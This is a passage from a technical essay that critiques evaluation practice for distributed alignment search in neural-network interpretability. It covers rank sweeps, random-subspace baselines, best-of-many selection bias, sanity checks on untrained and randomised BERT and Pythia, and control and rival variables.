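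The main results give the IIA at each layer and position but not the width that produced it, so a reader can't tell whether two sites with the same score used 50 dimensions or 400. A single learned width also doesn't show how much IIA would fall at half that width, as a curve of IIA against width would. The stated training objective includes no penalty for extra dimensions, so the learned width may be larger than the smallest sufficient rank. In the arithmetic study, the subspaces took up just over half the activation, yet intervening on them almost never changed the carry as predicted. Reporting the width next to each IIA and rerunning ordinary DAS at a few smaller ranks would fill most of these gaps.

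### A study in which the rank is the finding

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a rank sweep to estimate how many dimensions carry a model's internal signal that an answer is correct. Their data come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They swap a subspace of the last token's activation between a correct and an incorrect example, which should flip the prediction. They try nine ranks from 1 to 32, at one layer in each of five models, and score the results by AUC (also called AUROC).

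| Model | Best rank | AUC at best rank | AUC at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect in these models. They base this claim on DAS alone, although they also ran two other kinds of intervention. One pushes activations along a direction, which shows that the direction has an effect but not how many others do. The other erases directions. Erasing one direction can be enough to make a yes-or-no concept undetectable to a linear classifier, so successful erasure is consistent with either one dimension or eight.

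A similar objection applies to DAS, however. Even if swapping three dimensions flips the prediction, the network may hold the same information in other dimensions that the swap left unchanged. The sweep therefore puts an upper limit on how many dimensions must be swapped to produce the effect, but the network may use more.

The exact peaks are weak evidence too. The scores at rank 32 are only 0.009 to 0.034 below the peaks, and each comes from a single seed. In a companion sweep with ordinary classifiers on the same five models, the standard deviation between data splits was about 0.01 to 0.04 at both the best rank and rank 32. The paper also lists as a limitation that it ran the causal tests on each dataset's training partition. Extra dimensions should make training data easier to fit, so the decline at rank 32 may reflect the difficulty of optimising a larger subspace more than the size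 of the network's own representation. A handful of dimensions is plausibly enough, but there is little reason to think that GPT-2 needs five and GPT-2 Large needs one.

### Random subspaces of the same rank

A random subspace of the same rank, k, shows how much of the score comes from copying any k dimensions at that site. On average, it carries k/d of the squared length of the difference between the two activations, where d is the number of dimensions in each activation. For rank 16 in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, that is 0.7%. An edit this small rarely changes the model's output. In one of Muratore and Mathis's multiple-choice tests on this model, a random subspace and no edit both scored 33.3%. At low rank, the random baseline therefore adds little to the no-intervention baseline. The random baseline is a harder test when the subspace takes up half the activation.

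In the Alpaca study, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53 at one of the best sites. The less successful high-level models gained less from the learned rotation, with best scores of 0.70 and 0.72 compared with about 0.60 for a random one. Their random score is higher because fewer of their swaps should change the answer.

Muratore and Mathis compare methods more broadly on the causal-variable tasks of MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They compare their own method, which learns a subspace without a prepared set of counterfactual pairs, with the benchmark's published DAS scores and with random subspaces of the same rank. At each layer they take the best of two or three token positions. The table gives the mean IIA over layers, in percent, with the best layer in parentheses.

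| Task and variable | Gemma-2-2B, random | Gemma-2-2B, DAS | Llama-3.1-8B, random | Llama-3.1-8B, DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiple choice, answer letter | 19 (28) | 95 (97) | 16 (31) | 94 (100) |
| Simple multiple choice, position of answer | 33 (33) | 77 (93) | 33 (33) | 77 (91) |
| Science questions, answer letter | 18 (27) | 88 (94) | 17 (28) | 88 (99) |
| Science questions, position of answer | 33 (33) | 76 (88) | 33 (33) | 74 (84) |
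| Two-digit addition, carry | 26 (26) | 31 (35) | 26 (26) | 54 (65) |
| RAVEL, continent | 61 (62) | 75 (85) | 62 (62) | 75 (83) |
| RAVEL, country | 50 (51) | 57 (67) | 51 (51) | 58 (64) |
| RAVEL, language | 55 (55) | 62 (70) | 56 (57) | 63 (70) |

DAS beats a random subspace by a wide margin on multiple choice but only slightly on some of the other tasks. For the country variable in Gemma, DAS reaches 67% at the best layer, compared with 51% for a random subspace. Half of the RAVEL test pairs ask about a different attribute and should keep their original answer, so an intervention with no effect can score about 50%. For the carry variable in Gemma, DAS beats a random subspace by 5 points on average and 9 at the best layer.

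The score for the answer's position is a constant 33% because the benchmark averages three kinds of pair equally, and an edit that changes nothing gets only one kind right. In that kind, the base and source differ only in their option letters, so the answer should stay the same. When Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS at one site in Gemma, it averaged 91.7% over the three kinds but 89.5% on the pairs whose answer should not change, so the edit broke about a tenth of those pairs.

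The score at the best layer shows whether DAS can find a working subspace at any layer, while the mean over layers also includes layers where the variable may not exist yet or may no longer matter. For the position of the answer in the simple multiple-choice task, the best layer scores 14 to 16 points above the mean. This suggests that DAS works much better at some depths than at others, and a curve over all layers would show which ones.

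A stricter control is to train the edits made in the random subspace too. In a steering experiment, Muratore and Mathis trained the same small controller to write edits inside different frozen subspaces of equal rank. It produced the requested answer 34.2% of the time in a random subspace and 81.7% of the time in the DAS subspace, so the choice of subspace matters even when the edit can be larger. But it reached 83.9% in a subspace made from principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, so in this test the DAS subspace had no advantage over one chosen without any causal objective.

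### Choosing the best of many runs

Suppose a researcher tries every combination of 12 layers, 6 ranks and 3 seeds, which makes 216 runs, and scores each run on 100 test pairs. Suppose also that every run has a true accuracy of 0.5, which is chance. The standard deviation of each measured score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. The highest of 216 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if the researcher reports only the best run, the reported accuracy will be about 0.5 + 2.8 × 0.05 = 0.64.

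Using more test pairs reduces the bias. With 1,000 pairs per run, the best score would average about 0.54. Real runs also tend to give similar results, because they share test pairs and neighbouring ranks often lead to similar subspaces. This makes the bias smaller than for independent runs, but it is hard to say by how much.

Choosing a run on one set of data and reporting its score on another removes the bias. The researcher picks the best run on 100 tuning pairs, where the best score averages 0.64, and then scores only that run on 100 new test pairs. The test pairs played no part in the choice, so the expected score is the run's true accuracy, 0.50. If some runs really are better, they will usually score higher on the tuning pairs, and the test score is still an unbiased estimate of the chosen run's accuracy. This works only if the researcher doesn't choose again after seeing the test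 score.

If a researcher uses held-out pairs to choose the layer and position, the IIA on those pairs is biased upwards. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), a summary of the Alpaca work, describes scoring alignments on a held-out test set and reports the maximum IIA over all layers and positions, which has this bias.

Cho and colleagues estimated this bias for their ordinary classifiers, though not for DAS, by choosing the layer and rank on inner splits of the data and measuring performance on outer splits. It was small, at 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2 Large. Their classifier results also suggest that the layer deserves more attention than the rank. In one model, AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across layers with the rank fixed at five, but only from 0.86 to 0.92 across ranks at the best layer.

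Geiger and colleagues say they report the best of three seeds because the search depends on its starting rotation, and *Interpretability at Scale* defends the same practice because gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution. Reporting the best run is reasonable if the claim is only that a good alignment exists, since one successful run is enough to show that. This selection also can't explain the near-perfect scores, because chance adds very little to the best of three scores when each is based on thousands of pairs. But readers need all three results to know how often the search succeeds.

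Repeating a run with new seeds measures only part of the uncertainty in a score. Muratore and Mathis ran their own method with three seeds at one site and found a spread of 0.9 percentage points. All three runs used the same test set of about 120 pairs, so the spread doesn't include the error that comes from the choice of test pairs. At a score of 90%, a sample of that size has a 95% margin of error of roughly 5 points. Most of their other benchmark scores come from a single seed.

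Rerunning the whole experiment can change the result by more. Muratore and Mathis also reran DAS on a task in which GPT-2 has to pick the right name to complete a sentence. The benchmark scores this task by squared error, so lower is better. The published DAS error for one variable was 2.08, but their rerun gave 2.93, compared with 3.69 for a random subspace. DAS's lead over the random subspace was less than half as large in the rerun as in the published results.

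## Running the search on untrained and randomised networks

If DAS gets a high IIA on a network that cannot do the task, the score must come from the search, because the network has no learned computation to find. Researchers can therefore repeat an experiment on a null network, which should not use the hypothesised variable, and compare the two scores. The simplest null network is an untrained one.

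*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a 2026 blog post, applies this idea to BERT. It follows a 2018 method for testing saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced learned weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, and checked whether the maps changed. The maps from one method, Guided BackProp, stayed the same after the upper layers were randomised, so they could not explain anything those layers had learned.

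DAS fits a new rotation to each network, so it may find one that makes even random weights produce the predicted outputs. Saliency methods carry a different risk, because they apply a fixed formula that may ignore the weights. A low DAS score on an untrained or randomised network is reassuring only if a high score was possible. If no edit changes the network's output, the score will be low however powerful the search is.

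### The original test on random networks

In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on frozen, randomly initialised networks whose accuracy on hierarchical equality was 50%, which is chance. The input always had 16 dimensions, four for each object, while the size of the hidden layers varied. In small networks, DAS could not raise IIA above chance. IIA increased only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. According to *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, it reached 0.64 with a hidden layer 256 times as wide as the input, which would be 4,096 neurons.

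Width helps the search because each neuron in a random layer responds to an arbitrary mixture of the inputs. With thousands of neurons, there will by chance be a direction along which activity differs between matching and non-matching pairs of objects, and another that pushes the output towards True. Intervening on a subspace that combines the two can change the output roughly as the high-level model predicts, even though the network never learned to compare objects.

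Geiger and colleagues had expected the increase and concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The blog post calls the same increase worrying and points out that the paper did not repeat the test for BERT.

A score of 0.64 is far below the near-perfect scores for trained networks, so it gives no reason to think that random structure produced those. But it casts doubt on middling scores, such as the 0.65 to 0.67 for the high-level model with two variables at layer 7 of BERT. Those scores are hard to interpret without an untrained BERT for comparison. A width of 4,096 is also common in language models, including the Olmo models in the arithmetic study.

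Overfitting may explain part of the 0.64 score, because a rotation this large has far more free parameters than the main equality experiment had training pairs. If the score was measured on training pairs, some of the increase could disappear on new pairs.

### Why an unrestricted alignment map always works

The problem becomes much worse when the alignment map can be any invertible function. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, if a network and a high-level model both solve the same task, some alignment map between them gives an IIA of 100% on all possible pairs.

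To illustrate the idea behind the proof, suppose the map turns each activation into two coordinates, one for the hypothesised variable and one that the edit never changes. The map can assign each input a unique number and use it for both coordinates, so that input 1 becomes (0.1, 0.1) and input 2 becomes (0.2, 0.2). Copying the first coordinate from input 2 into input 1 gives (0.2, 0.1).

No input produces this combination without an edit, so the map can turn it back into any unused activation. The combination also identifies the source and base inputs, which determine the high-level model's prediction. The map can therefore turn (0.2, 0.1) into an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. It can do the same for every other pair, like a lookup table with an entry for each swap.

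| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are | There are enough real numbers to label every input and enough spare activations for every swap |
| Different inputs give different activations at every layer | The map can tell the inputs apart |
| At every layer, some activation produces each possible answer | The map always has somewhere to send an edited state |
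| The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the variables in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | One coordinate always keeps the identity of the base |
| The network solves the task | Unedited inputs already give the right answer |

Sutter and colleagues prove in an appendix that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights, if its activations are real numbers of unlimited precision. They acknowledge that the third assumption can fail, because a language model's final layer may be unable to give some tokens the highest probability, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

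Untrained networks violate the last assumption, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But the construction barely relies on that assumption when the edits are at a single layer. A swap between two different inputs always creates a new combination of coordinates, and the map can send it to a suitable activation whether or not the network's output was correct for either input. The network's errors matter only when the edit changes nothing, for example because the base and the source are the same.

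The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map, or that a map fitted to some pairs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem also doesn't cover standard DAS, which applies the same rotation to every input. Once that rotation sets the subspace, the formula h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b) determines the edited activation. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much a rotation can achieve on a network that has learned nothing.

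### Non-linear maps on networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues compared three alignment maps. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a greedy search selects which ones to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in standard DAS. The non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network that is invertible by design. They scored all three on pairs they had not used in the search.

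The networks for hierarchical equality had three layers of 16 neurons, and the maps were fitted to 1.28 million pairs. In trained networks, the linear map's IIA for the model with both comparisons fell substantially by the third layer, while the RevNet's IIA was close to perfect at every layer. A researcher using only the RevNet would have missed this drop, which is evidence about where the network keeps the two comparisons in an easily usable form.

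In untrained networks, the most flexible RevNet exceeded 80% accuracy (chance is 50%) at the first layer in the best of five seeds. The test pairs contain objects that the search never saw, so the RevNet can't have relied on a lookup table for the training objects and must have learned something close to the comparison itself. Untrained networks also often exceeded 80% on a second logic task.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but the search did not always find one. For the high-level model that stores only the identity of the first object, IIA stayed around 50% with all three maps, even on trained networks. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activation, so the network had not lost the information. When fitted to only 1,000 training pairs, the RevNet reached an IIA above 0.99 on those pairs, but with the full training set it never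 passed 0.55, even on the pairs used to fit it, probably because it was too small to store the lookup table that the proof describes.

The language-model experiments used indirect object identification, in which the network must identify who receives something. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the answer is Juana. The high-level model has a single variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. If the giver's position differs between the source and base sentences, the swap should make the network choose the other name in the base sentence.

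Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn the task. But the RevNet reached 100% IIA at the middle layer of all four models when they were untrained. It did slightly worse on the two smaller models after training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models bunch together late in training, which makes the information in them harder to reach.

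In the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the search's loss hardly moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then dropped suddenly. Stopping a search too early could therefore produce a low score for an untrained network when a longer search would have reached a perfect one. The searches on the two smallest models also needed higher numerical precision and a different learning rate to succeed.

The test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, even the RevNet found no alignment in the untrained 410-million-parameter model, while it still reached 100% in the trained one. This is a good argument for testing on new entities, although it wouldn't have helped with hierarchical equality, where the RevNet did well on objects that weren't in its training data.

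### Rotations on the same networks

The RevNet results should not count against standard DAS, which uses a linear map. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the linear map's results were much closer to what a researcher would hope for.

| Network and test | Non-linear map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Equality network, untrained | Over 80% | Low at first, rises as the network trains |
| Equality network, trained | Near-perfect at every layer | High at first, falls sharply by the third layer |
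| Pythia-410M, untrained, names may overlap | 100% | Well short of perfect |
| Pythia-410M, trained, names may overlap | 100% | Close to perfect |
| Pythia-410M, untrained, new names | No alignment found | No alignment found |
| Pythia-410M, trained, new names | 100% | Reasonably high |

The same difference appears across the training checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the untrained one, so its score gave almost no information about what the model had learned. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

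A four-layer RevNet reached high IIA at most checkpoints, but its IIA dipped at step 1,000. The model may then be predicting mainly from word frequency, with little use of context. If so, an edit would have little effect on the output, even though the activation may still carry the necessary information. A partly trained network can therefore be harder to align than a random one, and IIA need not rise steadily across early checkpoints.

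The linear maps' scores track the model's ability, which supports using rotations in practice, at least at these sizes. A method that scores highly only once the network can do the task is much more informative than one that always scores highly. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that linear maps are therefore the right choice, but say that they cannot justify this formally. They also found that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so a rotation may do part of the task too.

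### The BERT checks and the chance line

*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* repeats the natural language inference experiment at layer 9 of BERT, with 256 dimensions for each variable and 24,000 training pairs. On the trained network, three seeds gave IIAs of 0.892, 0.872 and 0.952, compared with the 1.00 that Geiger and colleagues reported. The post uses the highest, 0.952, as its baseline, although the average is 0.905.

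On a BERT with random weights, IIA was 0.360 with 64 dimensions per variable, 0.385 with 128 and 0.393 with 256. The post takes 0.50 as chance and counts these scores as a clear pass. But scores this far below chance are suspicious, because a search optimised to make the predicted answers more likely should not end up wrong almost two thirds of the time. On 1,920 pairs, the number Geiger and colleagues used for testing, an accuracy of 0.36 would be about 12 standard errors below 0.50.

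The task scores suggest an explanation, which is that the random BERT almost certainly gives the same answer to every input. The post measures task performance by F1, which combines the share of a class's examples that the network finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. The random BERT has an F1 of 0.333. A network that always gives the same answer gets this score when the two labels are equally common, because its F1 is 0.667 for that answer and 0 for the other, which averages to 0.333.

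The IIA figures look like averaged F1 scores too. If 48.8% of the test pairs have one label and 51.2% have the other, always predicting the first label gives an average F1 of 0.328, and always predicting the second gives 0.339. Both numbers appear among the post's IIA scores for heavily randomised networks. This is only an inference, because the post defines IIA as the proportion of successful swaps, but averaged F1 fits the scores much better than accuracy does.

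If that is right, the scores for random BERT are slightly above what a constant answer would get, but they still show no sign of an alignment. A network that gave its less common answer on a random 8% of pairs would be right half the time and have an average F1 of about 0.393.

More importantly, there may be no edit that could have changed the answer. The edit adds PPᵀ(h_s − h_b) to the base activation, and this can never be longer than the difference between the two activations. Because the edited token is the same in every sentence, its activation in a network with random weights may differ very little between sentences, so even the best rotation could make only a tiny change. The low score would then result from the network hardly responding to edits, and would provide little evidence about what DAS can do with random structure.

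The same doubt applies to the small networks in the original test, because a network that always gives the same answer also gets 50% accuracy on balanced labels. To address this, researchers could add a constant to one of the output scores so that the unedited random network gives each answer half the time. They could also report how often the edit changes the answer. If it almost never does, the test was too easy to pass.

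### Randomising BERT one layer at a time

The post's second test starts with the trained BERT and randomises it from the top down. It presumably fits a new rotation at each step, since a rotation fitted to the old upper layers could not be expected to work with random ones. BERT's 12 layers are numbered from 0 to 11, and each row below includes all the randomisation in the rows above.

| Part randomised | Task F1, no edit | IIA as reported |
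|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Layer 10 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Layer 9, the site of the edit | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Layer 8 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Layers 7 to 0, one at a time | 0.333 | 0.328 to 0.416 |
| Embeddings, so that everything is random | 0.333 | 0.339 |

*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* interprets this decline as a sign that DAS depends on what the network has learned, as it should. IIA is high when the learned weights are in place and falls as they are removed, with most of the drop in the layers around the site.

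The row for layer 10 is more troubling. If the site is the output of layer 9, everything above it is now random, so no learned mechanism remains that could read either variable. Without an edit, the network gives the same answer to every input, yet the search finds a rotation that scores 0.699. With balanced labels, accuracy can't be lower than the average F1, so at least about 70% of the edited outputs matched the prediction, whichever of the two metrics the score reports.

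This is possible because the activation at the site still comes from trained layers and carries information about both variables. BERT adds each layer's output to the activation that enters it, so random layers pass on much of what they receive. The search only has to find directions that carry that information and happen to affect a random classifier. An IIA of 0.70 on the trained BERT would therefore be weak evidence that the network uses the two variables. The actual score of 0.952 is well above that, so the trained upper layers make a difference.

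The row for the classifier has a similar explanation. With a random classifier, IIA falls only a tiny amount, but the unedited network has an F1 of only 0.760. The edited network therefore matches the high-level model more closely than the unedited network solves the task, probably because the search chose directions that the bad classifier happens to read correctly. This resembles the linear maps whose IIA exceeded the Pythia model's accuracy. The post instead concludes from the tiny fall in IIA that the causal structure lies in the representations and not in the classifier.

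The post contrasts DAS with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It cites a February 2026 study in which partly random, frozen versions scored as well as fully trained ones on standard measures. The post's claim that DAS does not have this problem is fair for near-perfect scores on BERT but too strong for scores around 0.7.

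### Shuffled labels and random variables

The third test in *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* keeps the trained network but makes the hypothesis meaningless. One version keeps the base and source inputs and shuffles the predicted outputs. The other gives each example two random yes-or-no values and generates the pairs from a high-level model that uses them. IIA was 0.507 with shuffled outputs and 0.503 with random values.

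Here 0.50 is the correct chance baseline under either metric, provided the edited network gives both answers about equally often. The trained BERT can change its answer, so these results don't share the weakness of the random network's results.

A run with shuffled labels can show how much the search can memorise only if it is scored on training pairs. Shuffled labels on new pairs are unpredictable, so IIA on those pairs would be about 0.5 even if the rotation had memorised every training pair. With three blocks of 256 dimensions, the choice of subspaces has 196,608 free parameters, about eight for each training pair, so the parameter count doesn't rule out memorisation.

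The post argues that the search could not memorise the wrong labels, partly because the training loss was 77 for the correct high-level model, 680 for shuffled labels and 2,373 for random variables. These losses are totals, and their meaning depends on whether they cover one epoch or all five. Giving each answer a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 per pair. If the loss is averaged within each batch, this adds up to 260 over the 375 batches of one epoch, or 1,300 over all five epochs. A loss of 680 over one epoch would therefore be worse than an uninformative guess, which would support the post's argument, but over five epochs it would suggest considerable memorisation. The post describes the loss as reaching a plateau, which fits a total for each epoch better.

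Even on the favourable reading, the result applies only to this number of training pairs. Random labels would be much easier to fit with 500 pairs. Both hypotheses are also obviously wrong, as the post acknowledges, so they are easier to reject than a plausible high-level model that the network doesn't implement.

### Choosing a null network

A fully untrained network is the easiest null network to make, but it differs from the trained one in several ways at once. Its activations carry the information in a different form, its later layers have learned nothing, and its output may hardly change. Other null networks can match the trained one in some of these ways.

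| Null network | What a high IIA would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully untrained | The search can build the effect from random structure | The output may not respond to edits |
| Trained up to the site, random above it | Information at the site is enough, with no learned use of it | The random layers may not respond to edits |
| Random up to the site, trained above it | The search can control trained layers using random features | The trained layers receive activations unlike any they saw in training |
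| Early checkpoint | The score appears before the ability | The network may have partly learned the task |
| Trained on another task | Learned features and a responsive output are enough | The other task may need the same variable |

Randomising only the layers above the site is probably the most useful of these controls when a researcher claims that the network uses a variable. The activations at the site are the same as in the original experiment, so the difference between the two scores comes from the layers claimed to use the variable. This control can give a much higher baseline score than a fully random network, as in the BERT experiment, where the scores were 0.70 and 0.39 respectively.

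A network trained on another task would avoid the problem of an output that never changes. For hierarchical equality, a researcher could train the same architecture to compare the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, and then search for the comparison of the first with the second. The output would depend on the same four objects, but computing it would not require that comparison. A suitable task is harder to find for language models, because they may already have learned the variable from general training on text.

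Early checkpoints are convenient when the developers have released them, and they show whether IIA rises as the model learns the task. A fully trained model that is too small to learn the task, such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia, can serve a similar purpose.

The search should be run on a null network in the same way as on the trained one. If the trained network's score is the best of three seeds and six ranks, the null score should be too, and the search should run long enough to get past a plateau like the one in the smallest Pythia model. Testing 20 untrained networks instead of one also shows how much the null scores vary. If the trained and null networks were equivalent, the trained one would score highest of the 21 only about 5% of the time.

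## Control variables: what the subspace should not encode or change

Besides testing a null network, which keeps the hypothesis but removes what the network has learned, researchers can keep the trained network and change the variable. They can search for an arbitrary variable that the network has no reason to compute, which shows how much the search can achieve by itself. They can also search for a rival variable that would explain the same behaviour, such as an object's identity instead of whether two objects match. Finally, they can check what else a swap changes, because a subspace that controls a city's country may also control its language.

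### Arbitrary variables and selectivity

Control tasks began as a check on probes. A powerful probe can learn a task from its own training examples, so its accuracy may be weak evidence about the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it could do only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 4 points, so its high accuracy on parts of speech would be weak evidence about the network.

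Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) adapted the idea to interventions in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of short sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and therefore call for different next words. After "John walked because", for example, a language model should prefer "he", and after "Jane walked because" it should prefer "she". The benchmark measures how far an edit moves the odds from the base's word, y_b, to the source's word, y_s:

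effect = log[p(y_b) / p(y_s)] + log[p\*(y_s) / p\*(y_b)]

Here p is the model's probability for a word before the edit and p\* is its probability afterwards. The control task keeps the sentences and the two groups but replaces the words to predict with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she". Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task.

Suppose "he" is ten times as likely as "she" before the edit, and "she" is ten times as likely as "he" afterwards. The effect is log 100, or about 4.6. If a search on the control task can shift the odds between "dog" and "give" by a factor of 20, the control effect is about 3.0 and the selectivity is 1.6. The search can then produce an effect almost two thirds as large as the original with meaningless outputs.

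DAS had larger effects than the other methods in the benchmark, including linear probes. But unlike a probe, DAS trains on the output that the benchmark scores, so this correction matters more for DAS.

The control in *CausalGym* tests something narrower than the original control. It replaces the output words but keeps the grouping of the sentences, so a subspace that encodes gender is still useful on the control task. A large control effect therefore shows that the search can connect a real variable to an arbitrary output, not that it can find a variable the network never computed.

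A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's design would give each name a random yes-or-no label, keep that label fixed across sentences, and train DAS to swap it. Testing on new sentences with the same names would show how much the search had memorised about them. The shuffled outputs and random values in the BERT checks can't show this on new pairs, because their random assignments change from one example to the next.

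### Rival variables in the original experiments

Geiger and colleagues tested a rival variable that solves the task in each of their two tasks. Such a rival is harder to reject than an arbitrary variable, so it makes a harder test.

For hierarchical equality, the alternative high-level model stores the identity of the first object and leaves both comparisons until later. It gives the right answer to every input, so the network's accuracy can't rule it out. Its IIA was between 0.49 and 0.55 at every layer, width and rank, while the model with both comparisons reached 1.00. A third high-level model, which stores only the left comparison, scored up to 0.99 at the first layer. This doesn't count against the main hypothesis, because a network that computes both comparisons also computes the left one.

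The two hypotheses make different predictions. Because the objects are random vectors, a first object copied from the source will almost never match the base's second object. The identity model therefore predicts that the left comparison is false after every swap. If the subspace instead holds the result of the comparison, a swap will copy "true" whenever the source's left pair matches. If half of the sources have a matching left pair, such a subspace will agree with the identity model's predictions on half of the identity pairs, so the main hypothesis predicts that the identity model will score 0.50.

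An edit with no effect would also score about 0.50, so the low score is only informative alongside the main model's high score. The low score also doesn't show that the network has lost the first object's identity, since Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activation in a network trained on the same task.

The rival for natural language inference did much better. It stores the identity of one of the two words that differ between the sentences. At layer 9 of BERT, it scored 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.96 to 1.00 for the model with entailment and negation. At layer 7, the rival scored 0.88 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.67, although each model has its own pairs, so the scores may have different floors. The main text describes the stored word as the one in the premise, while the appendix describes swapping the one in the hypothesis sentence.

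A test of the entailment variable can't settle whether a subspace stores the entailment relation or just the two words. Whether "taxi" entails "car" depends only on the words, so a subspace that stores both will also transfer the relation between them. It will get a perfect score even if the network has not yet computed the relation at that layer.

Geiger and colleagues fitted a second rotation inside the learned subspace to test whether half of the subspace's coordinates behaved like the identity of a single input. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for this test was 0.50 to 0.51 for the left comparison in hierarchical equality and 0.97 to 0.98 for the entailment variable.

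This changed how they interpreted their perfect scores. They concluded that the equality network does compute an abstract relation and no longer stores the objects in that subspace. In BERT, they described what had looked like an entailment relation as a "data structure" holding the identities of two words. The IIA for entailment was still 1.00, but it no longer supported the claim that layer 9 represents entailment.

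The same results also show that a gap of three to five points between two hypotheses may come from the search rather than the network. A 64-dimensional half of the 128-dimensional entailment subspace scored 0.97 for word identity, while a direct search of the whole layer for a 64-dimensional subspace scored only 0.94. With 128 dimensions, the figures were 0.98 and 0.93. Any part of the entailment subspace is also part of the layer, so the direct search could have found these better solutions but did not.

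Another problem is that a subspace that stored only the entailment relation could pass many of the word-identity pairs. To keep the examples meaningful, Geiger and colleagues chose new words that were more general or more specific than the base's premise word. A general word like "vehicle" is likely to be the more general word in the source sentence as well, so the source would often have the same entailment relation that the identity model predicts for the edited base. The second rotation could then place that relation in the half it swaps.

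The two accounts do predict different answers for some pairs. Suppose the base has "dog" in the premise and "poodle" in the hypothesis, and the source has "animal" and "mammal", with no negation in either. Neither premise entails its hypothesis, so copying the source's relation into the base should leave the answer unchanged. Copying the word "mammal" should change it, because a dog is a mammal. A test set made of pairs like this would show whether the subspace stores words.

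### A hypothesis that fits at every layer

The entailment result is an example of a more general problem. If a subspace carries everything that determines a variable, swapping the subspace will have the same effect as swapping the variable. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) give a clear example in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10, X, Y and Z, and asked which quantities the model had computed by each layer.

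They tested seven high-level models, each with one intermediate variable. The variable could be a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the full sum. The predictions are easy to tell apart. For the base 2 + 3 + 4 and the source 6 + 1 + 9, they are:

| Variable copied from the source | Calculation after the swap | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 + 3 + 4 | 13 |
| Y | 2 + 1 + 4 | 7 |
| Z | 2 + 3 + 9 | 14 |
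| X + Y | 7 + 4 | 11 |
| Y + Z | 2 + 10 | 12 |
| X + Z | 15 + 3 | 18 |
| X + Y + Z | 16 | 16 |

DAS searched for each variable in a subspace of up to 256 dimensions of the combined activations of all six tokens. The single-number models fitted well up to layer 4. Between layers 4 and 11, the single-number and partial-sum models fitted only partly, though the X + Y model fitted better than the other two partial-sum models. The full-sum model fitted perfectly at every layer.

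This doesn't mean that GPT-2 has added the numbers by the first layer, because a subspace that holds X, Y and Z separately will transfer the source's answer just as well as one that holds their sum. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model, because it requires only that a 256-dimensional subspace carry enough information to determine the answer.

By the same reasoning, a subspace that holds X and Y separately can pass the test for X + Y. Evidence that the model has added the numbers comes from failed tests for the single numbers and partial sums. At layer 11, the search could no longer swap any of these reliably, so the model appears to have finished adding by then. Testing only the full sum would have given perfect scores at every layer and shown almost nothing about where the addition happens.

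Pîslar and colleagues use the trivial model to measure how much a hypothesis explains. They assign each input to one of several high-level models and define the strength of the combined hypothesis as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect IIA but a strength of zero. On a second task, evaluating logical formulas, single hypotheses covered at most about half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while some combinations covered 75% or 88%.

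Like the dense groups in Li and colleagues' graphs, those coverage figures are probably too favourable, because the algorithm chose inputs whose swaps had succeeded.

### Rival variables for comparing quantities

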